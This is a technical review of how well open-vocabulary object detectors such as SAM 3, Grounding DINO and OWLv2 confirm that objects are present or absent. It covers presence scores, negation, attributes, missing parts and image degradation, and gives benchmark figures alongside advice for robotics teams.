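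Images closer to a robot's own view are harder. In a second test set, SA-Co/Silver, SAM 3's MCC is 0.76 on footage from DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, and 0.62 on video from head-mounted cameras. Grounding DINO-T scores 0.15 and 0.10. Part of SAM 3's drop may come from the mix of present and absent objects, since 94% of the phrases in SA-Co/Silver name something that is not in the image.

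### The presence score or the training data?

SAM 3 uses early fusion and takes one phrase at a time, a combination that should produce the most false reports if the attention argument of Ruis and colleagues is right. Yet it is much better than OWLv2, a late-interaction detector, at detecting whether an object is present. Either the presence score or the training could explain this, and Carion and colleagues tested both.

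Adding the presence score raised the MCC from 0.77 to 0.82. Localisation F1 fell from 65.4 to 63.4, so cgF1 rose by only 1.5 points, from 50.7 to 52.2.

The training data had a larger effect. SAM 3's hard negatives are phrases that do not apply to an image but for which an earlier version of SAM 3 returned masks. The MCC was 0.44 with no hard negatives in the main training set, 0.62 with five per image, 0.67 with 15 and 0.68 with 30. Localisation F1 hardly changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from better judgement of presence.

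The two experiments come from different training runs, so their figures are not directly comparable. The runs with hard negatives used a smaller, more briefly trained model and skipped the later stage of training in which SAM 3 learns its presence score. They also started from a lower MCC, which left more room to improve. The presence score closed about 22% of the gap to a perfect MCC of 1, and the hard negatives closed about 43%. It seems safe to conclude that hard negatives can greatly reduce false reports without a presence score. The experiments don't show how much a presence score would achieve without hard negatives.

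When Carion and colleagues trained the smaller model only on existing public collections, with some absent phrases added, its MCC was 0.46, the same as the plain OWLv2's. Adding their own high-quality annotations raised the MCC to 0.71. Those annotations come from the same process as the benchmark, and only about 7% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold are missing from SAM 3's training data. SAM 3's lead over detectors that never trained on such data therefore overstates the advantage of its design.

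Carion and colleagues gave the older detectors, Grounding DINO and LLMDet, 30 phrases at once because this worked much better than one at a time, and chose each detector's threshold on LVIS. Without the extra phrases, the gap would have been even wider.

Ruis and colleagues doubted that training on absent objects could scale. SAM 3's developers addressed this by looking for image-phrase pairs that their current model got wrong. Their high-quality training set contains about 129 million pairs in which the phrase does not apply to the image. AI models did much of the checking, which cut the average human time per absent phrase from 30 seconds to six in a trial on food and drink. The small gain from increasing hard negatives from 15 to 30 per image suggests that this method has limits too, at least for a model of that size.

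### Objects that SAM 3 locates but does not report

A presence score can make a detector less accurate at counting, where the objects are usually known to be there, as when someone asks how many cups are on a table. Carion and colleagues found that an internal version of SAM 3 counted correctly in 94.0% of the images in one benchmark with the presence score off, and in 89.3% with it on, so they left it off for counting.

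Unusual phrases can lead to many more missed detections. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) ran SAM 3 on images that contained the prompted concept and measured how often it returned at least one detection. The median across concepts was 99% of images for ordinary object names, 91% for shadows, mirrors and transparent objects, 2% for phrases about how an object relates to its surroundings, such as "camouflaged object", and zero for edges and skeletons of shapes.

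To find out whether the model had failed to locate these things, Wu and colleagues used a second output of SAM 3, a map that gives each pixel's probability of belonging to the concept. SAM 3 normally applies the presence score to this map, but they used the map without it. The table shows how closely the map matched the correct region.

| Images | Prompt | Images with a detection | IoU of the pixel map |
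|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent objects | "glass" | 93% | 0.878 |
| Transparent objects | "see-through object" | 1% | 0.840 |
| Camouflaged animals | the animal's name | 67% | 0.797 |
| Camouflaged animals | "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.767 |
| Camouflaged animals | "camouflaged object" | 2% | 0.473 |

The maps for "glass" and "see-through object" are almost equally accurate, but a robot that used the second phrase would nearly always get no detections. Wu and colleagues compared 18 pairs of a noun and a descriptive phrase, and the noun produced detections more often in every pair. The presence score evidently reflects how familiar the phrase is as well as what is in the picture.

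Even a harmless-looking addition to the prompt can make a model return nothing. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 returned no masks on any tested image when the prompt was "a photo of a" followed by the class name, although the bare name worked. The paper attributes this to SAM 3's training on bare names. The same addition made Grounding DINO lose many correct detections, but not all of them.

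SAM 3.1 has the same weakness. Its medians for the four groups are 99%, 92%, 2% and 0%, and its scores rank the test sets in almost the same order as SAM 3's, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

### Setting the presence score to one

Wu and colleagues then set the presence score to one and changed nothing else. On the images of camouflaged animals, the IoU of SAM 3's ordinary output for "camouflaged object" rose from 0.010 to 0.469, almost matching the pixel map's 0.473. Across the eight test sets of camouflaged or conspicuous objects, the change closed 74% to 99% of the gap between the two outputs. This is strong evidence that the presence score, rather than a failure to find the region, caused the empty outputs.

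This result is weaker evidence that SAM 3 recognised anything as camouflaged. All the images contained the target, and SAM 3's match scores are trained only to locate an object on the assumption that one is present. A model that outlined the most likely animal in each picture would also do well in this test. The comparison of "glass" with "see-through object" is more convincing, because the presence score for "glass" was high on the same images.

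Setting the presence score to one also removes most of the model's ability to return nothing. Wu and colleagues measured how often each system responded when a concept was present and how often it returned nothing when the concept was absent.

| System | Responds when the concept is present | Returns nothing when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3, presence set to one | 90.5% | 22.4% |
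| Grounded SAM 2 | 82.8% | 38.4% |
| SAM 3, fully fine-tuned | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| UNVEIL, one phrase at a time | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| UNVEIL, joint query | 94.3% | 97.5% |

The two columns cover different concepts. The first averages seven tasks, two of which concern edges and skeletons, so SAM 3 would score much higher than 35.9% on ordinary nouns. The second averages three sets of absent concepts, two of which use "camouflaged object" or "salient object". SAM 3 rarely returns anything for those phrases even when the object is there, so much of its 99.6% score requires no judgement of whether the object is present.

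### Learning presence from checked absences

UNVEIL, proposed by Wu and colleagues, keeps the division between "where" and "whether" but retrains both parts. One part learns to draw the pixel maps. A separate presence decoder learns from images that contain the concept and images that people have confirmed do not. During training, this decoder uses the features behind the maps but cannot change them. Each phrase has its own threshold, chosen on labelled images to balance the two kinds of error. UNVEIL can run alongside SAM 3 without changing SAM 3's output.

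UNVEIL correctly returned no map for "camouflaged object" in 97.4% of background images that contained none, and for 98.0% of the absent LVIS classes. The 84.7% in the table is an average over three sources, so UNVEIL must have correctly returned nothing for only about 59% of the third, which consists of scenes with neither a camouflaged nor a conspicuous object by that collection's definition.

The presence decoder does worse when another object is in view. With a single prompt, UNVEIL reported a "camouflaged object" in 79% of images from a collection chosen for objects that stand out. The decoder may partly have learned to separate pictures with a prominent object from pictures without one. The remedy is a joint query, which asks for conspicuous and camouflaged objects together and uses an extra module to decide which are present. In scenes with only conspicuous objects, this module reduced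 false reports of camouflaged ones from 77% to 12%. But Wu and colleagues built it for this one pair of phrases, and a robot would need similar training data for every pair it might confuse.

Their tests of absence do not cover glass, mirrors or shadows either. UNVEIL maps transparent objects very accurately when they are present, which would help a robot arm avoid a glass vase, but it is unknown how often it reports transparent objects that are not there.

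UNVEIL with a single prompt is no better at judging whether an object is present than SAM 3 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. Its advantages are that it produces better maps and leaves SAM 3 unchanged. Fine-tuning all of SAM 3's weights on this data lowered its MCC on SA-Co/Gold from 0.815 to 0.740, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, lowered it to 0.707. Fine-tuning SAM 3 for a few difficult phrases may therefore make it less reliable for all the others.

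Adapting a model with only a few labelled examples can do more damage to its judgement of presence. *Steering to the Point* (2026) compares ways of adapting models that segment objects from prompts, and tests them with the absent class most similar to something in the image. On 142 LVIS images, a model adapted with LoRA correctly returned nothing for 36.6% of these classes, compared with 54.9% for M2C and 84.5% for the paper's own method. All three did worse than the model without adaptation. LoRA and M2C drew better masks for the classes that were present, so a team that checked only those masks would choose the models with the most false reports.

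*TAG* (2026) describes a less laborious correction, which retrains SAM 3's presence decision using yes-or-no labels for whole images. One part of the training pushes each presence score towards the correct answer. Another compares the classes in the image with the three absent classes that have the highest presence scores, and penalises the model when an absent class ranks too high. A robotics team could collect these labels quickly because nobody has to outline objects.

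### What a presence score leaves undecided

The presence score applies to the whole picture. If a real child is sitting on the sofa, the presence score for "child" should be high, and only the match score can stop SAM 3 from also reporting the coat by the stove. A similar problem arises when a robot must find one particular object. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) found that, in cluttered scenes for robot arms, SAM 3's presence score did no better than chance at telling scenes with a hidden target from those with a visible one, partly because another object of the same kind may be in view. The robot could crop the picture to the area around the stove before running SAM 3, but this would remove some of the context that the presence score is meant to use.

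SAM 3 processes each phrase separately, so the other phrases on a list cannot change a result, but the results can conflict. *CoCo-SAM3* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows SAM 3 returning overlapping masks for "sofa" and "towel", and argues that scores for different phrases are not on a common scale. Its correction compares all the names at every pixel and uses the presence score as additional evidence. SAM 3 also often accepts misleading names for objects in edited images, so a high presence score does not guarantee that the name is right.

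A learned judgement of presence is hard to add to other detectors. Zhang and colleagues tried one with LLMDet-L to choose which extra names to add to a prompt. Compared with their simpler method, NoM, it prevented 1,925 wrong object labels but caused 1,493 new ones, and they could not confirm an overall gain in accuracy.

Suppression of real objects matters more for some prompts than for others. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses SAM 3 to confirm what a conventional detector has found, with everyday classes from the Pascal VOC collection, such as potted plants. The system wrongly rejected 5% of the detector's reports as unfamiliar objects, but SAM 3 had failed to confirm a real object in only 0.27% of cases, and the rest were the conventional detector's mistakes. The presence score itself probably causes few problems for a robot that prompts for "child" or "cup", provided the object is clearly visible.

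To answer "Where is the cup?" when it knows that the cup is in view, the robot can set the presence score to one and take the best match. For "Is the cup on the shelf?", the presence score and the training on hard negatives both help by reducing false confirmations. If the robot needs to know that an area is clear, the presence score adds a second way to miss something, since a low score can rule out a region that fits the prompt well. If the score were set to one in this case, SAM 3 would report something in most empty scenes, and the robot would hardly ever proceed.

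A robotics team can at least record the two scores separately. If SAM 3 returns nothing, with a presence score of 0.02 and a match score of 0.9, the object may be absent or the phrase may be unfamiliar to the model. The team can tell which is more likely by trying the same phrase on pictures that contain the object. If SAM 3 returns nothing for those either, its empty results for that phrase are not evidence that the object is absent from the room.

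## Which kinds of statement can a detector confirm?

A detector can return a box for "person without a helmet" as readily as for "person", but confirming the longer phrase requires much more evidence. The detector would have to find a person whose head is visible and establish that there is no helmet on it. If it responds only to the word "person", the robot receives the same box and label as it would if the detector had checked for a helmet.

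To find the region that best fits a phrase such as "red mug", a detector only has to score that region above the others in the picture. If there is only one mug on the table, any detector that recognises mugs will pick it, whatever its colour. To determine whether the phrase is true of that region, the detector has to score it above the threshold when the mug is red and below the threshold when the mug is blue.

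A model's skill at locating things that are in a video is a poor guide to its skill at rejecting descriptions that match nothing there. *Towards Generalized Spatio-Temporal Grounding in Long Videos* (2026) tested 12 models on descriptions of things in videos, including 342 descriptions that matched nothing in the video. Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna, located real targets about equally well, but Gemini rejected 70% of the false descriptions and GPT only 30%. All 12 models were better at rejecting a description taken from another video than one with a single wrong colour, action or state.

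### Two labels for one object

Average precision (AP) can hide this difference. *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture with one red car and one blue car. A detector that ignores colour might label each car both "red car" and "blue car". Half of its reports for each label are right, so it gets an AP of 50 without distinguishing the colours.

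The OVDEval benchmark contains about 20,000 images with labels that are wrong in one respect, such as the colour, the verb or a missing "not". The corrected measure, NMS-AP, keeps only the highest-scoring label when several boxes cover the same object. The table shows ordinary AP followed by NMS-AP.

| Kind of label | GLIP | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Common object (COCO) | 51.3 → 48.9 | 55.3 → 52.5 |
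| Colour | 6.7 → 3.7 | 12.4 → 9.4 |
| Material | 15.9 → 7.4 | 15.5 → 9.0 |
| Position | 48.1 → 30.9 | 77.4 → 67.5 |
| Relationship | 33.2 → 10.0 | 35.3 → 10.7 |
| Negation | 51.8 → 29.3 | 67.3 → 52.5 |

The drop within a row is more informative than the differences between rows, which do not rank the tasks by difficulty because a colour label competes with about five wrong ones and a negated label with only one. The drop is small for common objects, but Grounding DINO loses more than two thirds of its score on relationships because it often gave a wrong label the highest score. Training on RefCOCO, a collection of descriptions such as "the man on the left", probably contributed to its good result on position.

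### Common objects

Detectors are most dependable when the prompt is the ordinary name of a common object. A cup or chair can be recognized mostly from its own shape and surface, and the training data contain many examples. In Yao and colleagues' test, five of the six detectors gave mostly high scores to correct COCO labels and low scores to incorrect ones. For negated labels, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

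CAFE, the benchmark introduced in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tests whether this holds when the picture contains misleading clues. It has 2,146 edited images, each with one prompt that is true of the edited object and one that is false but plausible. Three people checked every case. The images fall into three groups:

- In 1,111 images, the edit changes the object's surface. A suitcase has a giraffe's markings, and the false prompt is "giraffe".
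- In 593 images, the edit changes the surroundings. A teddy bear sits in snow, and the false prompt is "polar bear".
- In 442 images, the edit changes the material. An aeroplane consists of cloud, so "cloud" is the true prompt and "real airplane" the false one.

A system accepts a prompt if it returns at least one mask above its threshold. The benchmark gives the share of false prompts that each system accepted, f, and the MCC of its yes-or-no answers. With equal numbers of true and false prompts, the share of true prompts accepted, t, follows from

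MCC = (t − f) / √((t + f)(2 − t − f)).

The last column below comes from this formula.

| System | False prompts accepted: surface | Surroundings | Material | All | True prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% | about 80% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 23.6% | about 80% |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1% | 4.7% | 63.3% | 14.9% | about 49% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | about 89% |
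| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% | nearly 100% |
| SAM 3 with checks by GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% | about 97% |

OpenSeeD accepts the fewest false prompts of the systems without GPT-5.5, but it also rejects about half of the true ones. Grounded SAM 2, which pairs a detector such as Grounding DINO with a newer version of SAM, accepts almost all prompts, true or false. Its masks for true prompts are nearly as good as SAM 3's, with a localisation F1 of 60.3 against 65.4.

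SAM 3 labeled the teddy bear in the snow "polar bear", but such mistakes are not typical. It accepted fewer than 8% of the false prompts in that group and, by the same formula, about 94% of the true ones. Its acceptance of a prompt is therefore fairly strong evidence when the prompt is an ordinary noun and the object is clearly visible, even in pictures edited to mislead.

On images with a changed material, SAM 3 accepted 66% of the false prompts but only about 42% of the true ones. It seems to rely on the object's shape, which the edit preserves. In the published examples, only an adjective makes the false prompt false, as in "real airplane" for a cloud shaped like an airplane or "living dove" for a crystal sculpture of a dove. Many people would accept "airplane" for the cloud, so the test mainly shows that words like "real" and "living" have little effect. A robot that mistakes a doll for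 a child is therefore unlikely to do better with the prompt "real child".

Checks by GPT-5.5 more than halved the errors involving material but raised those involving surroundings from 7.9% to 12.0%. Each CAFE image contains only one edited object, so the results do not show what would happen if a real child and a doll were in view together.

### Car models and other fine distinctions

To confirm "Ford Focus" rather than just "car", a detector needs a clear view of some small detail and must have learned which name goes with it. *GUIDED* (2026) gives the example of the headlamps, whose shape distinguishes a Focus from a Ford Fiesta.

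Detectors without special training can hardly confirm an object's specific type, such as the brand or model of a car. *SL-Ground* tested a version of Grounding DINO that scored an AP of 48.4 on COCO. On photographs of cars, its AP was 9.6 for body types such as "SUV", 1.0 for brands and 0.3 for 189 specific models. After training on car photographs, its AP rose to 70.3 for body types and 40.1 for brands, but only to 10.3 for models.

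Part of the problem is that Grounding DINO scores a name word by word. "BMW X3 SUV" and "BMW X5 SUV" share two of their three words, and "X3" means little by itself. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness with long descriptions of retail products. When a description mentioned a line of small text on the packaging, the detector drew separate small boxes around printed text in response to the word "text".

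*SL-Ground* instead represents each full name by a single vector from CLIP's text encoder. This raised AP for car models to 86.0 when the detector was trained on all 189 names. Some of the gain came from training with more wrong names per picture. With only as many names as a word-by-word detector could fit in its prompt, AP was 70.6, compared with 14.5 for a word-by-word detector that also used CLIP.

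But the new design scored only 0.9 on car models when it had not been trained on cars. Scoring whole names helps a detector learn fine distinctions, but the detector still needs training examples of them. The training also lowered the model's AP on COCO from 48.8 to 30.5. A robotics team that needs to recognise one particular type of gas bottle can probably train a detector to do so, but it should keep the original model for its other prompts.

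### Colour and material

*The devil is in the fine-grained details* (Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues, 2024) introduced FG-OVD, the standard test of how well detectors recognise attributes. A language model used human annotations to write a description of each object, such as "a lamp with a white plastic shade and a grey metal pipe". The researchers then made false descriptions by replacing attributes, for instance "plastic" with "velvet". The detector had to choose between the true description and five false ones.

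The false descriptions in the "Trivial" version belong to entirely different objects, while those in the "Hard" version differ from the true one by a single attribute.

| Detector | Trivial | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Detic | 69.7 | 11.5 |
| Grounding DINO | 62.7 | 16.6 |
| OWLv2 (large) | 63.2 | 25.4 |

A detector that located objects as well as in the Trivial test but picked one of the six descriptions at random would score about a sixth of its Trivial result. For Detic, that would be 11.6, almost exactly its actual score. Grounding DINO and OWLv2 did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

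Colour was the easiest attribute for most detectors. With two false descriptions instead of five, OWLv2 scored 53.3 on colour, 36.9 on material, 23.3 on pattern and 12.2 on transparency. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the web captions these models learn from mention colours far more often than patterns or transparency. *DSAA* (2026) offers a second explanation, that the object's name influences the detector's response much more than the attribute does.

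Newer methods have improved these results considerably. *SL-Ground* lists Hard test scores of 17.0 for Grounding DINO and 16.6 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, so more training alone did not help. *GUIDED* scores 35.1, *DSAA* scores 38.5, and SL-Ground scores 53.5 after fine-tuning for this benchmark. The methods differ in their earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one design.

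Even a perfect score on FG-OVD would only show that a detector can pick the true description from a list that contains it. If a robot prompts only for "red gas bottle", the detector has no other description to compare, and a blue bottle may score high enough to be accepted. Adding "blue gas bottle" and "grey gas bottle" to the prompt would bring the task closer to FG-OVD. A simpler way to check colour is to prompt for "gas bottle" and measure the colour of the pixels inside the mask, which works as long as the lighting is reasonable.

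### Missing parts

Inspection often requires checking whether an object is missing a part, such as the guard on a saw. One approach is to prompt the detector with the part's name and treat no detections as a sign that the part is missing. This works only if the detector responds to the part itself rather than to the kind of object that normally has one.

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MissingBench-Verified* with 452 pairs of images, each a real photograph and a copy from which they had removed one essential part, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle. They prompted three detectors with the part's name and recorded the highest score anywhere in the image.

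The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen original image scores higher than a randomly chosen edited one. A value of 0.5 means that the scores do not indicate whether the part is there. The other columns use each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | AUROC | Reports the part when it is present | Reports the part when it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.635 | 85.8% | 74.1% |
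| YOLOE | 0.593 | 16.6% | 9.5% |
| Grounding DINO | 0.490 | 90.0% | 89.2% |

Suppose half of the kettles a robot inspects have lost their spouts. A "spout" box from OWLv2 would raise the probability that the spout is there from 50% to only 54%, and getting no box would raise the probability that it is missing from 50% to 65%. A box from Grounding DINO would leave the probability that the spout is there at 50%. Changing the threshold would not help much. Even with the best threshold for each detector, accuracy averaged over the two kinds of image was 61% for OWLv2, 57% for YOLOE and 51% for Grounding DINO.

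In some of these reports, the detector may have put a box around the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues did not check where the highest-scoring box was, so a rear wheel could have produced a high score for "front wheel". Editing also changed the resolution of most images, which may have shifted the scores a little. Even if both problems affected the results, the method would still be unreliable for a robot, which would receive the same misleading boxes.

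Vision-language models did better, but not well enough to replace an inspector. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues asked nine widely used models whether the named part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the originals but recognised that the part was missing in only 40% to 70% of the edited images. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 70%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 47%. All nine failed on 73 of the images.

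Three human annotators judged 98% of the edited images correctly. That figure is slightly inflated because Luo and colleagues re-edited images that at least two of the three had misjudged.

When Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming the missing one, the models ranked in the same order, so their errors were not just a reaction to the question. The researchers also told the nine models that an object detector had not found the part. This raised the average success rate from 51% to 58% when the message came before the question, and to 66% when it came after a first answer, with a request to reconsider. Depending on the model, between 44% and 85% of the initial errors remained.

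In that experiment, the detector's message was simulated and always correct. A real Grounding DINO at its default threshold would have returned an empty answer for only 11% of the images with a missing part, so it could rarely have given the warning.

A vision-language model may contain the information needed for a correct answer even when its answer is wrong. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it separated edited from original images with an AUROC of about 0.9, compared with 0.82 for the model's own immediate answers. However, the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of the editing, since in a further test it did just as well on a region far from the missing part.

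### Relations between objects

To confirm that a cup is on a shelf, a detector must find both objects and check how they are arranged. Tumu, Shinde and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Grounding DINO on about 12,600 descriptions of objects in real photographs. Most of the descriptions mention at least one spatial relation. Across the full set, Grounding DINO found the right object in 70.9% of cases.

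That is a good result for finding objects, but it overstates how well the detector understands relations, because in many pictures the object's name was enough. OWL-ViT, given only the name and no description, found the right object in 56.3% of cases. Grounding DINO's accuracy was 83% for relations such as "in" and "on", 81% for "near" and similar words, and 69% for relations such as "left of", "above" and "behind".

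Every description in this test was true of something in the picture, and Tumu and colleagues always took the highest-scoring match. The test therefore does not measure how Grounding DINO would respond to "the cup on the shelf" when the cup is on the floor. Bianchi and colleagues make the same criticism of this type of test in general, because a model can do well without learning to reject a description. OVDEval's relationship test, in which false labels differ from true ones only in the verb, is more relevant to a robot that must confirm a statement. Grounding DINO's NMS-AP on that test was 10.7.

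Carion and colleagues note that SAM 3 does not support such descriptions, but *SAM3-I* (2025) proposes training the model further to follow longer instructions directly.

A robot with a depth camera can often avoid the problem by prompting for "child" and "stove" separately and measuring the distance between them. The same approach works for "above", "left of" and, with some care, "on". It does not work for "plugged in" or "holding", because the objects may be in almost the same position whether the statement is true or false. It also does not work for many hazards that arise from a whole situation.

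### Negation

"Person without a helmet" is even harder to confirm, because it depends on something the picture does not show. *What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors often return the same boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". Grounding DINO had a false-positive rate of 63% on OVDEval's negation test and 67% on D³, another benchmark of descriptions.

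Grounding DINO scores a phrase word by word, so when prompted with "person without a helmet" it is likely to return people who are wearing one. A person matches "person" either way. If they are wearing a helmet, the region also matches "helmet", which may raise the score even though the helmet makes the phrase false.

Training data contain few examples of negation. People rarely caption a photograph with what is missing from it. Kang and colleagues report that negation words make up about 0.08% of the words in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, and 0.04% in Flickr30k, another such collection. They also found that detectors pay little attention to "not", which the detectors' text encoders separate from the word it modifies.

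They addressed both causes by generating about 91,000 captions with negations and by merging the vectors for phrases such as "not lying" into one, with extra weight on "not". Grounding DINO's false-positive rate on OVDEval's negation test fell from 63% to 44%, and its NMS-AP rose from 36.8 to 47.6. Yao and colleagues had measured 52.5 for Grounding DINO, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. The improvement was smaller on the images in D³, where the false-positive rate fell only from 67% to 63% with a smaller version of the training set.

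In another of their tests, the detector had to choose the correct caption from four, some of which contained negations. Before the extra training, Grounding DINO did slightly worse than guessing, choosing correctly 22% of the time. Afterwards, it chose correctly 33% of the time.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mastering Negation*, trained detectors on sets of four descriptions of the same object. For a red object, these could be "red" (true), "blue" (false), "not blue" (true) and "not red" (false). This raised AP on negative descriptions by up to 5.7 points. The gain is modest, but robotics teams could usefully copy the four-way design to test detectors. If a detector gives similar scores to "person with a helmet" and "person without a helmet", both on pictures of people wearing helmets and on pictures of people without them, neither phrase is a reliable check.

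Turning the negation into a positive requirement is safer. Suppose a machine may start only if nobody nearby is without a helmet. The robot can prompt the detector for "person" and "helmet", and let the machine start only if the detector finds a helmet on the head of every detected person. If the detector misses a helmet, the machine stays off longer than necessary. The dangerous errors are labeling a cap "helmet" and missing a person entirely.

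## What makes a detector miss an object that is there?

A robot that checks every detected person for a helmet cannot check people the detector misses. When it finds no one without a helmet, the reliability of that result depends on how often the detector misses people.

Suppose a child is beside the stove in a share π of the robot's checks. Let h be the chance that such a child is hidden from the camera, and v the chance that the detector misses a child who is visible. The overall miss rate is m = h + (1 − h)v. If the detector never reports an absent child, the chance that a child is there despite an empty answer is

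πm / (πm + 1 − π).

If there is a 10% chance that a child is present (π), a 20% chance that the camera does not show a child who is present (h), and a 10% chance that the detector misses a child the camera does show (v), then a report of no child lowers the chance that one is present from 10% to 3%. A perfect detector would lower it only to 2.2%, because it cannot report a child whom the camera does not show. If v were 50%, the chance would fall only to 6%.

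The miss rate v rises when the child looks small or blurred, when the scene is unlike the training images, and when someone has tampered with the scene or the model, so a team can't look it up once and reuse it.

### Out of view or hidden

Household robots often fail to find objects even when nobody interferes. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) ran a simulated robot through 1,199 tasks that involved fetching an object and putting it somewhere. In 860 of them, the robot never located the object, and it would have been wrong each time to conclude that the object was absent. That figure combines navigation and detection failures, so it doesn't show how often the detector alone was at fault.

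Evidence on partly hidden objects is limited. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) found that pixelating images reduced detectors' accuracy by nearly the same proportion whether or not objects overlapped. Overlap may still cause detectors to miss objects, because a detector that missed most half-hidden cups in both sharp and pixelated images would produce the same result.

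### Small, blurred or noisy

Small objects tend to get low scores even in good photographs, and poor image quality lowers the scores further. In *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image*, Wu (2025) degraded COCO's 5,000 validation photographs in four ways, at five levels each, and ran six detectors on them. The table gives AP for four of the detectors at the most damaging level of each kind of degradation.

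| Images | Grounding DINO-T | OWLv2 (large) | OWL-ViT (B/16) | Detic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3 | 34.3 | 24.9 | 22.8 |
| Darkened | 28.5 | 33.8 | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| Random noise | 18.1 | 28.2 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Blur | 15.1 | 26.0 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| JPEG compression | 1.6 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Darkening has little effect on most of the detectors, although it lowers a mid-grey pixel from 128 to about 45. Blur, which here replaces each pixel with the average of a 12-by-12 block, halves Grounding DINO's AP. The compression row uses the lowest possible quality setting, but at a setting of 20 Grounding DINO still reaches an AP of 23.5.

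OWLv2 looks the most robust, but its AP rises after moderate compression, from 34.3 to 36.4 for the large version and from 31.2 to 35.7 for the smaller one. Compression should not improve detection, so the original photographs may have been tested under different settings. If so, OWLv2's real losses are larger than the table shows.

Pathak and colleagues shrank COCO photographs and then enlarged them, which imitates a distant object or a heavily compressed video. Grounding DINO-T's AP fell from 48.5 to 29.3 and GLIP-T's from 46.6 to 26.2, while a large YOLO-World model's fell from 45.4 to 10.1. This last result conflicts with *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review that applied 15 kinds of corruption and found all three detectors remarkably robust. An average over 15 kinds can hide a severe weakness to one, so a team should test the degradation its own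 camera produces.

In the tests by Pathak and colleagues, the image encoder affected robustness the most. Detectors with similar encoders lost similar shares of their accuracy, even when their training data and the rest of their design differed. Saying in the prompt that the image quality was low made almost no difference.

Detectors handled pixelated images well when they contained one or two objects, but did progressively worse as the number rose to about ten. A test with one large object per picture will therefore overstate how reliable a detector would be on a cluttered kitchen counter.

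Losses from real weather are harder to measure because researchers rarely have photographs of the same scene in clear conditions. On one collection of driving scenes, GLIP-T had an AP50 of 46.6 in fog and 43.4 under partly cloudy skies. Fog is unlikely to have improved detection, but the foggy photographs show different streets, which may have been easier.

### Unfamiliar kinds of image

People on a street can be harder to detect than people in ordinary photographs. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested detectors on images with exactly one person. Grounding DINO-T found the person in 97.4% of the COCO photographs and 89.8% of the images from Waymo's driving cameras. YOLO-World's rate fell from 96.1% to 75.2%. Some of the people in the driving images probably appeared smaller, so the unfamiliar setting probably doesn't explain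 the whole drop.

Another way to estimate the loss is to measure how much a detector gains from training on the new kind of image. Raj and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, adapted a version of Grounding DINO to six specialised image collections. AP rose from 15.1 to 46.0 on aerial drone images, from 28.3 to 48.0 on aquarium animals and from 54.2 to 78.2 on thermal images, but only from 61.5 to 64.9 on vehicles. Part of each gain may come from learning how the annotators drew boxes and named objects.

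Retraining a detector for one setting can make it miss objects in others. When Pathak and colleagues retrained all of GLIP-T on driving scenes, its AP50 on those scenes rose from 31.4 to 66.4, but its AP on COCO fell from 46.6 to 3.0. A lighter method that left the original weights unchanged reached an AP50 of 55.2 on the driving scenes and kept an AP of 33.4 on COCO.

An unfamiliar phrase can make a detector miss an object, just as an unfamiliar image can. In SAM 3, for example, such a phrase can cause the presence score to suppress an object that the model has located.

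### Unexpected objects on the road

A robot checking that its path is clear cannot name everything that might block it, so it may have to use a vague prompt such as "object". Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested how well such prompts work. They started with 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with toys and other obstacles on the road, and chose scenes with one labelled object that was not too small.

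They then used an image generator to replace each object with something stranger. Its prompts combined up to four random nouns from a dictionary, and the generator repainted only an oval area where the original object had been. Each scene received 20 different objects. After the researchers removed the failures by hand, 3,539 images were left.

The table shows the share of labelled objects that each detector missed. An object counts as found if any box has a score of at least 0.1 and an IoU above 0.5 with it.

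| Prompt | Grounding DINO, real | Grounding DINO, painted | OmDet-Turbo, real | MDETR, real | YOLO-World, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 14% | 16% | 15% | 21% | 88% |
| "object", "animal" and "person" | 7% | 16% | 8% | 11% | 53% |
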